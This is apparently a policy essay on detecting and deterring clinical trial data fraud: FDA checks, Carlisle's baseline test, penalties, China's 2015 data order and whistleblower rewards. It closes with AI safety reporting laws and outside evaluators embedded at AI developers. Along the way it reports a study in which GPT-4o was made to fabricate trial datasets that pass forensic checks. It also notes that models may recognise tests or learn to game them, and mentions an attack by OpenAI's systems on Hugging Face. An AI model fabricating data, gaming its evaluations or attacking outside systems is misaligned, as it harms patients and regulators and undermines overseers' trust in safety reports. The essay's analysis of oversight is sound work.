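Because there is no threshold, the FDA collects other evidence. In April 2026, Ren described how reviewers investigate a suspicious study. They run the software, then check the laboratory's reports for unexplained repeat tests and figures that differ between reports. They also look at samples the laboratory measured twice as a routine check.

Reviewers then look up control applications, which are other companies' applications for the same drug in which a different laboratory analysed the blood samples. If the drug naturally produced matching curves, those studies should contain them too. Reviewers also ask the applicant to explain the anomaly and can request a for-cause inspection of the laboratory. If the problem seems systematic, they review every application that used the laboratory.

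In one of Ren's cases, the generic's peak level was almost three times the brand's in the first 30 volunteers and about a third of the brand's in the other 56. The applicant offered to repeat the study at another CRO but did not explain the difference. Reviewers also found studies that had failed at another CRO with many volunteers but passed at the suspect CRO with fewer. A larger study normally gives a narrower confidence interval, which makes it easier for an equivalent drug to pass, so if this pattern recurs, it is hard to explain innocently. These checks don't require a fixed similarity threshold, which makes the FDA's approach more convincing than any of its programs alone.

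### Carlisle's test and the value of patient data

Journal editors and doctors usually see much less of a trial's data than the FDA does. John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, developed a test that needs only the table of patients' ages, weights and other characteristics at the start of a trial. If the trial assigned patients to groups at random, any differences between the groups in this table are due to chance, and the p-values for those differences should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Groups that are too alike suggest that someone invented the data, while groups that are too different suggest that the randomisation failed or someone made an error.

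The test converts each variable's p-value into a z-score and combines the k scores:

Z = Σ z / √k

Suppose five variables each have a p-value of 0.79, so the groups are slightly more alike than usual on each. Each z is 0.81 and the combined Z is 1.80, and random assignment would make the groups this similar in about 4% of trials. But the formula assumes the variables are independent, and heavier patients tend to be taller and have higher blood pressure. If the z-scores have a correlation of 0.4, the denominator becomes √(5 + 5 × 4 × 0.4) = √13. Z falls to 1.12 and the probability rises to 13%, which is unremarkable.

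Carlisle's test has had successes. His 2012 analysis of one researcher's trials led to an investigation and 172 retractions, according to Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*. In November 2026 they published results from applying the test to 568 trials from across medicine. They expected 10% to have extreme results, and 26.2% did. The share fell to 17.1% when they assumed a correlation of 0.4 between all variables, and to 9.2% when they assumed 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 between every pair is unrealistic, so correlation probably explains only some of the excess. About a fifth of the extreme results might come from authors who confused standard deviations with standard errors.

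Most of the excess came from trials whose groups were too different. Someone fabricating a trial would normally want well-matched groups, so the result points more to errors and poor randomisation than to widespread fabrication.

Carlisle himself found a much better method. As an editor of the journal Anaesthesia, he began asking authors for spreadsheets with every patient's data. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, reports what he found in 526 submissions:

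| | Trials | With false data | Fatally flawed, in his judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The gap exaggerates the benefit of spreadsheets, because at first he requested them only for trials that already looked suspicious. A fairer comparison covers all submissions before and after March 2019, when the journal began routinely requesting spreadsheets from the countries that submitted the most trials. The share with detected false data rose from 4% to 29%. The baseline test would have been a poor substitute for spreadsheets, because 61 of the 73 trials with false data had baseline tables that did not look unusual at the 0.01 threshold.

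Carlisle counted impossible values and incorrect calculations as false data, along with copied rows, so the 44% is not an estimate of fraud. He decided alone which trials were fatally flawed, and he wondered whether his suspicions about some countries had made him search their trials harder. But he also missed some false data at first. In one trial that the journal had already published, he found copied blocks only when he sorted the spreadsheet by age, height and weight, and he spent more than 24 hours on that file.

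Later work at the same journal supports the case for patient data. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) found that problematic trials all came from single sites and tended to have fewer authors, but that editors could not otherwise reliably tell them apart from other trials. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that when the journal asked for patient data from 68 trials, it received data for 59. In six cases, authors found errors in their own manuscripts after the request, before anyone at the journal had pointed one out.

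### Fraudsters who know the tests

Fraudsters can also learn from every published test what to avoid. A computer can produce random final digits, and someone who copies real patients can change their details. Carlisle received three trials by the same authors in which some of the same patients appeared with altered ages, heights or weights. He noticed only when he looked at the three spreadsheets together. Schütz calls this an arms race and warns that a CRO might manipulate data in a way that evades the software or that nobody thought to program it to detect.

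AI makes trial data easier to fabricate. For *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets* (2025), Taloni, Coco and colleagues asked GPT-4o to invent data for three fictional studies of eye treatments. According to Scimex's *Fake medical datasets created by ChatGPT are pretty hard to spot*, the first 12 datasets contained 103 signs of fakery, including weekend visits and names that did not match the patient's sex. The researchers then built a custom version of the chatbot with instructions based on those mistakes and had it make 12 more datasets. They concluded that such a tool can produce data that pass forensic analysis as authentic. They did this in November 2024, with a model that is now old.

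Reproducing correlations is still difficult for AI models given only summary figures. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, gave three newer models the averages and ranges from 1,000 real hip fracture patients and asked each for 1,000 artificial patients. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the real averages almost exactly. But across 36 pairs of variables, the models' correlations were off by about 0.1 on average, and the worst was off by 0.71. These errors offer only limited reassurance, since each model had one attempt and wasn't given the real correlations, which a researcher with access to genuine patient records could supply.

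New tests have strengths and blind spots of their own. Hujoel and Hujoel (2026), in *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials*, compare the spread of results in a trial's two groups, using

lnCVR = ln[ (s/mean) in treated patients / (s/mean) in controls ]

where s is the standard deviation. In diabetes trials they treat values outside −0.54 to 0.47 as suspicious if they are also statistically significant. For example, if treated patients have an average blood sugar marker of 7.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and controls have 8.0 and 1.2, the result is −0.97.

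The test flagged fewer than 1% of simulated honest trials with 250 patients per group. The researchers then simulated fraud in trials of this size by replacing the worst results in the treated group with copies of the best one. The test caught only about 10% of these trials when they replaced half the group's results, and 85% when they replaced 90%. It also flagged 19 of 226 real diabetes trials, and 18 of those 19 had some other weakness. The most common was an unsuitable or unspecified statistical test, which is poor evidence of fraud.

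Physical evidence will probably become more important as fake data improves. An AI model can generate plausible patient records, but it can't produce the blood samples to match them. In the stroke trial, tests of stored blood samples provided the decisive evidence that patients had not received their drugs.

### What a flag justifies

A statistical flag is a good reason to ask for raw data, question the site or send an inspector to look at particular records, but it is not enough to accuse anyone. A tiny p-value can rule out chance without showing whether false data came from deceit or a mistake. For example, the New England Journal of Medicine investigated a trial called PREDIMED after Carlisle's test gave a p-value below 10⁻²¹, and the trial's report was later retracted. Carlisle lists it as the one case in which the false data he detected did not come from deceit.

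For this reason, *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, an article on spine surgery trials, advises against inferring either fraud or its absence from published data. It recommends judging whether a publication is reliable and leaving the cause of any problems to an investigation. This protects honest researchers, but investigations may be slow or never happen. Carlisle had great difficulty getting universities to look into suspicious trials, and 24 of the trials in which he had found false data later appeared in print, mostly in other journals.

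Editors and regulators therefore need to be able to reject data without proving fraud. The FDA already can, and this seems fair when several kinds of evidence support the rejection and the applicant has had a chance to explain them. The applicant is asking others to rely on the data and is in the best position to produce the original records.

A clean result justifies much less confidence than a company might hope. In *Questions about data manipulation*, a contributor to the bioequivalence forum warns companies against using the software as a cheap replacement for proper audits. Even if a company's study shows no sign of manipulation, the CRO that ran it may have manipulated another company's data, and regulators may then reject both studies.

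## Penalties for data fraud and whether they deter it

When regulators reject a CRO's studies, they punish every company that relied on those studies, including companies that knew nothing of the fraud. Fines and prison sentences fall on a narrower group, but prosecutors must first prove a crime. The table shows how long some of these penalties took after the inspection that exposed the problem.

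| Penalty | Who bears it | Example | Time after the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of approvals | The company that owns them | Able Laboratories | 3 months |
| Prison | The convicted person | Kirkman-Campbell, the doctor in the Ketek trial | 17 months |
| Rejected studies and lost sales | The CRO and its customers | Synchron | 22 months |
| Import ban | The factory's owner, and patients if supplies run short | Ranbaxy | 2 years 7 months |
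| Debarment | The convicted person | Kirkman-Campbell | 5 years 11 months |
| Fine and False Claims Act settlement | Whoever owns the company by then | Ranbaxy | 7 years 3 months |

Able's case was unusually quick because the company was already bankrupt and had asked the FDA to withdraw the approvals.

A late fine can penalize the wrong people. The Singh brothers sold their stake in Ranbaxy five years before the company settled with the government (Fortune, *The latest to claim fraud at generic Lipitor maker Ranbaxy*, 2013). The buyer, Daiichi Sankyo, therefore bore most of the cost of a fraud that began before the purchase, and it waited another three years for an award of damages against the brothers.

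The health department can also exclude a person or company from federal health programmes, which then stop paying for anything that person or company supplies. FDA Law Blog's *Drug Debarment Actions* (2017) says this can effectively end a career or business in health care. In 2016 a court upheld the exclusion of a drug executive for a misdemeanour that did not require intent to defraud. Exclusion should therefore worry managers more than debarment. Exclusion is harder to use against a large manufacturer, because patients in those programmes would also lose its drugs.

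### Who gets debarred

In late February 2026, the FDA's list of debarments over drug applications had 150 people, 142 of them banned permanently, and no companies. Its list of expired and terminated debarments had 62 entries in November 2026, none of them companies (FDA). Two people moved from one list to the other, so the FDA has debarred about 210 individuals over drug applications since Congress created the penalty in 1992.

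*FDA's Faulty Safeguards Against Corruption* (2008), a report by the Republican minority staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, examined why the FDA had not debarred any companies. It criticised the agency for not debarring several, including Bolar and Copley. Copley, a generic manufacturer in Massachusetts, had changed how it made four drugs without telling the FDA and falsified records to hide it. The company pleaded guilty in 1997 and paid $10.65 million, but the FDA never proposed debarment. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the military, did propose to bar Copley from its contracts, but then settled for promises about the accuracy of the company's data.

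When a congressman asked about another company, which had sold counterfeit ingredients, the FDA replied that the criminal penalties had "provided appropriate sanctions and significant deterrent to wrongdoing". It added that the crimes did not concern product applications. Companies can be debarred only for crimes related to the development or approval of generics, so a company negotiating a guilty plea has reason to prefer charges about drugs already on sale. Ranbaxy's false statements to the FDA, for example, appeared in annual reports on approved drugs, so mandatory debarment probably did not apply to the company.

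The FDA debars individuals more often than it used to. It averaged about 2.5 a year in the five years before the House report, and it debarred 13 in 2024 and 2025, according to Lachman Consultants' *Debarments Continue* (2025). Conduct in recent cases includes recording physical examinations that never took place and telling patients to throw away study drugs. The process may also be getting faster. PolicyRisk's *FDA Bans Drug Felon Bernardo Garmendia for Life from Industry* reports that the FDA debarred one man 21 months after his conviction for clinical trial fraud. It debarred a doctor eight months after a conviction for a false statement, according to PolicyRisk's *Matthew Teltser*. These are only two cases, but the House staff had found that an average of 38 months passed before the agency even started the process.

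### When fraud pays

Economists often describe deterrence with a simple model, which Gary Becker set out in 1968. Fraud pays when

gain > probability of punishment × penalty

Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million in total, and agreed with prosecutors that it had gained $100 million from its crimes. Given those figures, the fraud would have been profitable in expectation if the company had put the chance of punishment below 20% (100 / 500). This assumes that the company was indifferent to risk, that the $100 million covers the whole gain, and that the company valued a dollar in 2013 as much as a dollar in 2005.

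The second assumption is doubtful because the two sides agreed on the $100 million figure for the criminal case, while $350 million of the penalty settled wider civil claims. If only the $150 million criminal fine and forfeiture is counted, fraud would have been profitable at any probability of being penalized below 67%.

The third assumption is certainly wrong. If the company could earn 10% a year on its money and paid eight years after its gain, the $500 million would have been worth only 500 / 1.1⁸ = $233 million at the time of the gain, and the break-even probability would rise from 20% to 43%. A hypothetical $500 million loss from an import ban after three years would be worth $376 million at the time of the gain. Adding it would bring the total to $609 million and lower the break-even probability to 16%. A fine after eight years would have to be about $805 million to match that ban.

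An approval can also be worth far more than $100 million. Ranbaxy's generic Lipitor brought in over $600 million during its six months of exclusivity, according to BioSpace's *Lipitor Clone Gets Ranbaxy Laboratories $600 Million*. Nobody has shown that this approval rested on false data, so the figure only indicates how much a company might gain from a fraudulent one. Although it exceeds the $500 million penalty, it doesn't show that fraud would be profitable even if punishment were certain, because it measures sales. Ranbaxy had to pay to make and distribute the pills, and it shared the profits with the Israeli company Teva, according to domain-b's *Ranbaxy to share Lipitor profits with Teva* (2011).

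In the last quarter of 2011, Ranbaxy's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation were 25% of its sales, according to The Pharma Letter's *Ranbaxy posts $586 million loss due to charges*. A drug with little competition probably has a higher margin than the company average, so the table also uses 50%. Teva's half share is also an assumption.

| Profit as a share of $600 million in sales | Teva's share of the profit | Ranbaxy's gain | Fraud pays if the chance of a $500 million penalty is below |
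|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | $150 million | 30% |
| 25% | Half | $75 million | 15% |
| 50% | None | $300 million | 60% |
| 50% | Half | $150 million | 30% |

The chance of punishment is the chance that regulators discover the fraud multiplied by the chance that they then successfully penalize it. If they discover 30% of frauds and punish half of those, the overall chance is 15%. At that rate, fraud is profitable or breaks even in every row of the table.

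The model is weakest where it treats a company as one person. A manager can collect a bonus for an early approval and leave before the company is fined. Prosecutors charged no individuals at Ranbaxy. The chemists at Cetero earned more by finishing more runs and had little reason to think about their employer's legal liability. Personal penalties matter more to such people than company fines do, if they believe they will get caught.

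### Certainty, speed and size

Criminologists have mostly found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the size of the punishment. Daniel Nagin reached this conclusion about ordinary crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). The evidence that swift punishment deters is weaker. Companies might respond differently from burglars, since they have accountants and lawyers to assess the risks.

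In *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), Sally Simpson and colleagues reviewed the research on deterring companies. They found that punishment alone had no consistent effect and that governments got better results when they combined several measures. Much of the research is on areas such as pollution and workplace safety, where an inspector can measure the violation directly. Data fraud is harder to see, so raising the chance of detecting it probably costs more.

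Good evidence shows that drug companies offend repeatedly, but little evidence shows what prevents this. Denis Arnold, Oscar Stewart and Tammy Beck reported in JAMA in 2020 that 22 of 26 large drug companies paid a total of about $33 billion in penalties for illegal activities between 2003 and 2016. Most of that money was for offenses other than falsifying trial data, and the study could not show how the companies would have behaved without the penalties.

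### China's 2015 order

China came closer to testing how the certainty of punishment affects fraud. In July 2015 its drug regulator, then called the CFDA, ordered the companies behind 1,622 pending applications to check their clinical trial data. A company that found problems could withdraw its application without punishment and file again later. If it left the application in place and inspectors found false data, the regulator would refuse all the company's applications for three years, according to *The appearance and increase in the quantity and proportion*, an article on the costs of Chinese trials.

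The dates in CFDI's *Inspection Report for Drug Clinical Trial Data* (2016), from the regulator's inspection centre, suggest that companies responded more to the inspections than to the order. In the first five weeks after the order, they withdrew 317 applications, or 20%. Inspections began in October, and on 11 November the regulator announced its first rejections, of 11 drugs from eight companies. Between 26 November and 20 January it announced 805 more withdrawals. The threatened penalty had not changed, but companies could now see that inspectors were coming. However, some may have withdrawn later because they needed more time to go through old trials.

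From March 2016, the centre published the names of drugs ten working days before their planned inspections. Companies withdrew 16 of the 69 drugs it named.

By the end of June 2016, companies had withdrawn 1,193 of the 1,429 applications that needed trial data, or 83%, according to The Pharma Letter's *China FDA official views new drug clinical trial data verification* (2016). These figures come from the regulator. Caixin's *Top Court Makes It Illegal to Falsify Data in Drug Studies* (2017) puts the share at nearly half.

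Outsourcing-Pharma's *CFDA* (2016) reported that the regulator objected to news reports concluding that 80% of the data were fabricated. The regulator was right that withdrawals are a poor measure of fraud, because a company that had lost its records or run a weak study had the same reason to withdraw. But the regulator had also checked 117 of the remaining applications and rejected 30 because it doubted that the data were authentic. The companies behind those 30 had not withdrawn them, despite the threat of a three-year ban.

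Bioequivalence trials accounted for 26 of the 30 rejections. In one typical fraud, the laboratory used the same product as both the test drug and the reference drug. One employee had signed storage records for months before starting work at the hospital. Another laboratory reported 2010 results from an instrument whose factory certificate was dated March 2011.

Criminal liability followed in September 2017. According to *Does Your Research Compliance Need a Refresh?* (Tang, Giampetruzzi et al., 2017), people at trial sites, laboratories and CROs who falsify data can get up to five years in prison in serious cases, and five to ten if they also took money illegally. A company that knowingly uses the data to get a drug approved and then sells it can face charges for making or selling fake drugs. This law cannot explain the mass withdrawals, since most of them came more than a year earlier.

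It is unclear whether trials became more honest. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* reports that companies discontinued about 60% of the bioequivalence and related blood-level studies from 2016 and 2017, and treats this as a sign that the policy worked. But companies mostly cited commercial reasons or problems with the study design, and stopping a study is not evidence that its data would have been false.

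The offer of withdrawal was still worthwhile. By the end of June 2016, 366 inspectors had checked only 68 drugs, while companies had withdrawn more than a thousand applications. The disadvantage was that a company could withdraw an application containing invented data and lose only time. The FDA declined to offer anything similar when it wrote its Application Integrity Policy in 1991.

### AveXis and the late disclosure

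In the United States, AveXis risked much less by staying silent. On 24 May 2019 the FDA approved its gene therapy Zolgensma for children under two with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease and a leading genetic cause of infant death. At $2.1 million per patient, it was considered the world's most expensive drug. On 28 June AveXis, owned by the Swiss company Novartis, told the FDA that the application contained manipulated data. It had known of the problem since at least 14 March, according to an FDA memo described in *FDA Reviewing Data Manipulation in Application for Novartis Gene Therapy Zolgensma* (Mezher, 2019).

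The data came from a test of Zolgensma's potency in mice. The FDA needed the test to judge whether the version AveXis used in its first clinical trial was comparable to the version it used in a later one. BioSpace's *Kaspar Brothers Impeded Internal Investigation into Data Manipulation, Novartis Claims* reports that the manipulation mainly concerned the dates on which some of the mice died. Wilson Bryan, who wrote the memo, found no evidence of manipulated patient data. He believed that the FDA would have approved the drug anyway, but only after its target date of 31 May.

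The FDA warned in August 2019 that it might seek civil or criminal penalties over the manipulated Zolgensma data (FDA's *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy*). It closed the case in March 2020 without imposing any. Brennan (2020), in *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action*, reports that the agency classified its inspection of the laboratory as "voluntary action indicated", the middle of its three grades, and that the case might encourage other companies to wait until after approval to disclose data problems.

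According to RAPS, Novartis said it needed the time because the investigation was complex and involved comparing raw data on individual mice by hand. It denied that the timing was related to the approval. The complexity explains why the company did not have a full report by May, but it could have told the FDA that an investigation was under way. Novartis seems to have accepted this later, because it promised to report credible allegations about any pending application within five business days (Novartis' *AveXis data integrity* (2019)).

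The FDA was right to leave Zolgensma on sale, since the clinical results held up and untreated children were dying. It should still have penalised AveXis for the delay. The agency might well have decided in May that the children could not wait, but AveXis kept it from making that decision. In the deterrence model, the benefit to AveXis was an on-time approval, and the government penalty was zero. The company did dismiss two senior executives, and it faced a public scandal.

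### Limits on private lawsuits

Patients usually cannot sue a company for lying to the FDA, even if the agency does not punish the company itself. In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients who said that bone screws had injured them sued a consultant who had helped the manufacturer get FDA clearance. They argued that the consultant had lied to the agency about the screws' intended use, and that the FDA would otherwise have kept them off the market. The Supreme Court ruled that federal law blocks such state-law claims. It reasoned that Congress had given the FDA the power to punish fraud against the agency, and that lawsuits in 50 states would interfere with how the FDA chose to use that power. The Court also worried that applicants afraid of being sued would send the agency large numbers of documents it did not need.

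The ruling means juries don't have to guess what the FDA would have done with honest data. But it relies on the FDA, which has never debarred a company over a drug application and took no action over AveXis. Patients can still bring some other claims, for example that a brand-name drug carried an inadequate warning.

The False Claims Act is a federal law, so *Buckman* does not directly apply to it. Plaintiffs in these suits argue that the government, through programmes such as Medicare, paid for drugs it would not have bought had it known the truth. A GlaxoSmithKline subsidiary paid $600 million in 2010 over adulterated drugs, according to *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers*, a note from the law firm Wiley Rein.

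Suits over the approval itself are difficult because the plaintiff has to show that the lie mattered. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that when the government keeps paying after it learns of a violation, its payments are strong evidence that the violation did not matter to it. The same year, in *D'Agostino v. ev3*, a federal appeals court rejected a suit over a medical device partly because the FDA had left the device's approval in place. Another appeals court let a suit over HIV drugs proceed in *Campie v. Gilead* (2017), but the Justice Department then said it would seek dismissal, partly because the suit would burden the FDA with document requests.

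The FDA's caution about withdrawing drugs also protects companies in court. When the agency gives a generic a BX rating but leaves it on sale, Medicare can keep paying for it, and the company can cite those payments in its defence. Ranbaxy's case did not test this defence because the company agreed to pay a settlement.

Criminal cases depend on the Justice Department, which recently dissolved the branch that handled them. A new Health & Safety Unit took over the criminal work in December 2025, according to FDLI's *2025 Significant Settlements*, and its stated priorities include companies that conceal safety information from the FDA.

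### Paying whistleblowers

Insiders exposed the fraud at Ranbaxy and Cetero, and a whistleblower raised the alarm at AveXis, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Decides Against Zolgensma Data Integrity Penalties As Novartis Bureaucratizes AveXis*. Rewards might persuade more insiders to come forward. If a company gains $100 million from a fraud and has a 15% chance of being punished, the penalty has to exceed $667 million to deter it. If more tips raise that chance to 25%, the penalty only has to exceed $400 million.

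The best-known evidence on whistleblower rewards comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), a study of frauds at large American companies by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. Employees brought 41% of the frauds in health care to light, but only 14% in other industries. The False Claims Act could plausibly explain the gap, because it rewards people who report fraud against the government, and the government buys a lot of health care. Other differences between the industries could account for part of the gap.

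Interviews with whistleblowers provide some evidence against the objection that rewards encourage people to go straight to a lawyer instead of warning their employer. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 whistleblowers from drug company cases for a 2010 article in the New England Journal of Medicine. Of the 22 who had worked for the companies, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. The interviewees' cases had succeeded, and they may have remembered their own conduct as better than it was. Their accounts still fit those of Thakur, who joined an internal review at Ranbaxy before he told the FDA, and of Cisneros, whose employer took her concerns about the Ketek trial to the sponsor.

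Another objection is that offering insiders a share of the money recovered gives them a reason to wait while the losses grow. Thakur did not wait; he wrote to the FDA 20 months before he sued. But he received his $48.6 million almost eight years after his first letter, and an employee with a mortgage cannot rely on money that may take so long to arrive. False accusations are also a risk, although a tip about data is easier to check than most if the raw files still exist.

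The most serious problem for drug data is that a chemist who reports invented stability results before approval, when nobody has yet taken the drug, may get no reward. The False Claims Act gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, and the government has paid nothing for a drug still under review. The 1992 Act lets the FDA pay informants, but only when their information leads to a civil penalty, and never more than $250,000. Congress could fix this by letting the FDA pay a fixed sum for tips about pending applications, so that waiting would not increase the reward.

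### Why fraud keeps coming back

The penalties did not deter everyone. Able's chemists were falsifying tests by about 1999, less than a decade after the convictions in the generic drug scandal, and cases at Ranbaxy, Cetero, Synchron and Raptim followed. Some cheats also changed their methods. After 1993 laboratories had to keep samples of the pills, and several of the later cases at contract research organizations involved switched blood samples.

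Continued scandals do not show that the penalties failed. Suppose 100 companies commit fraud each year and the FDA catches 10% of them. If a crackdown halves the number of frauds and doubles the detection rate, the FDA will catch 20% of 50, which is still ten, and the public will see as many scandals as before. The generic industry has also grown and moved much of its testing abroad, so many of the later offenders had never faced the earlier penalties.

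Counting scandals therefore cannot show whether penalties deter fraud. The FDA could learn more by auditing a small random sample of studies every year, in addition to the ones it already suspects, and publishing the share of the sample with serious problems. Auditors would miss some fraud, but if they used the same methods each time, a falling share would be better evidence of deterrence than a drop in reported scandals.

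## What AI developers must report about safety, and who checks it

The FDA could audit a random sample of drug studies because companies must keep their test records and show them to inspectors. No American law gives a government agency similar access to an AI company's safety tests. The developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, choose the tests, run most of them and write up the results. California has required the largest developers to publish some of this information since January 2026. In the autumn, two of them announced that outside evaluators would work inside their companies.

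### Safety reports and the tests behind them

A developer usually publishes a system card with each new model. The card gives results from tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they argue from these tests and their safeguards that the danger is low. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a 186-page risk report in August 2026. Much of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, including that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It also lists reasons the company might be wrong, for example that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

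Here is an invented example of a typical test. A developer wants to know how often its model breaks rules when it works on its own. Staff write 400 tasks in a simulated office network, each with a restriction that gets in the way, such as a file the model may not open. The model attempts each task while software saves a transcript of its reasoning and commands. A second model reads the transcripts and flags violations, and people check a sample of its decisions. If the model breaks its restriction in 6 of the 400 runs, the violation rate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 3.2%.

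That figure can change a lot without anyone fabricating data. If the second model misses a third of the violations, the true count is nine and the rate is 2.3%. Somebody also has to decide whether to count runs in which the software crashed. In tests of ability, the number of attempts matters most. A model that solves a hacking task in 10% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so a company could truthfully report either 10% or 65%. A model with no violations in 400 runs could still have a true rate of 0.75%, which would mean 7,500 violations a day if it performed a million tasks a day.

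A bioequivalence study's result must fall between 80% and 125%, but these tests have no such pass mark. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the tests. An auditor with the full safety evaluation record, meaning the logs, settings, outputs, scores and exclusions behind a result, could confirm the 1.5%. But the record alone can't settle the scientific question of whether 1.5% in a simulated office is good evidence about real ones.

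### What the laws require

Most duties in California's SB 53 apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies some power to verify what they say. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, it must also report its assessment of catastrophic risk and say whether outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information is enough, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it counts only certain causes, such as weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control.

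Developers also use their best models internally, often before release. About every three months, they must send California's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from this use, and the state keeps the summary confidential. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), they must also report serious incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but must explain the redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years.

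| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
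| Approval before release | No | No | No |
| Raw test records | Not required | Not required | Only if the Commission asks |
| Government inspection | No | No | The Commission can test a model itself |

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but late amendments weakened the ban. They exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The legislature also dropped a plan to require independent audits from 2030, according to a California Legislature analysis.

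The good-faith exemption is fair to honest researchers in a young science. But it also means the state attorney general, who enforces the law, may have to work out what a company's staff believed, whereas the FDA can reject a study without looking into anyone's beliefs.

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois went further with a bill that requires an independent audit of developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The state has since enacted the bill, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). An auditor of safety practices can check that a company ran the tests it promised without recalculating any of the results.

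The European Union has the strongest powers. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, have its own experts test a model and order a company to withdraw it. It can also fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, even if the company was only negligent. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which asks them to send the Commission a safety report when they release a model and, in most cases, to use outside evaluators. They don't have to wait for the Commission to read the report before releasing the model. Most big developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

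No developer appears to have been publicly fined so far under SB 53 or the EU's rules for these models. The EU gained the power to fine four months ago. Outsiders will get their first official view of California's incident reports in 2027, when the state must publish an anonymised summary.

Congress could override the state laws. In June 2026 two members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, proposed blocking such laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them but would let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That power would be the first real equivalent of drug approval for AI models in the United States. Neither proposal had become law by the autumn. The states have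 prepared for a federal law by letting developers meet some duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside checking is voluntary. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

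In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all frontier developers to give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have. He described this as the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compared it to having supervisors work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise, after details emerged about an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

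Anthropic set its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* in October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. These are three of the arrangements:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
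| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of print | Narrow redactions, but no veto over the report | Confidential evidence, and anything learned only from staff unless OpenAI confirms it | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

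METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Goodfire, the fourth organisation, will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI covers only computing and office space, and Transluce takes no payment for the work. This removes the worst of the conflict of interest at contract laboratories,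 whose customers paid for every study.

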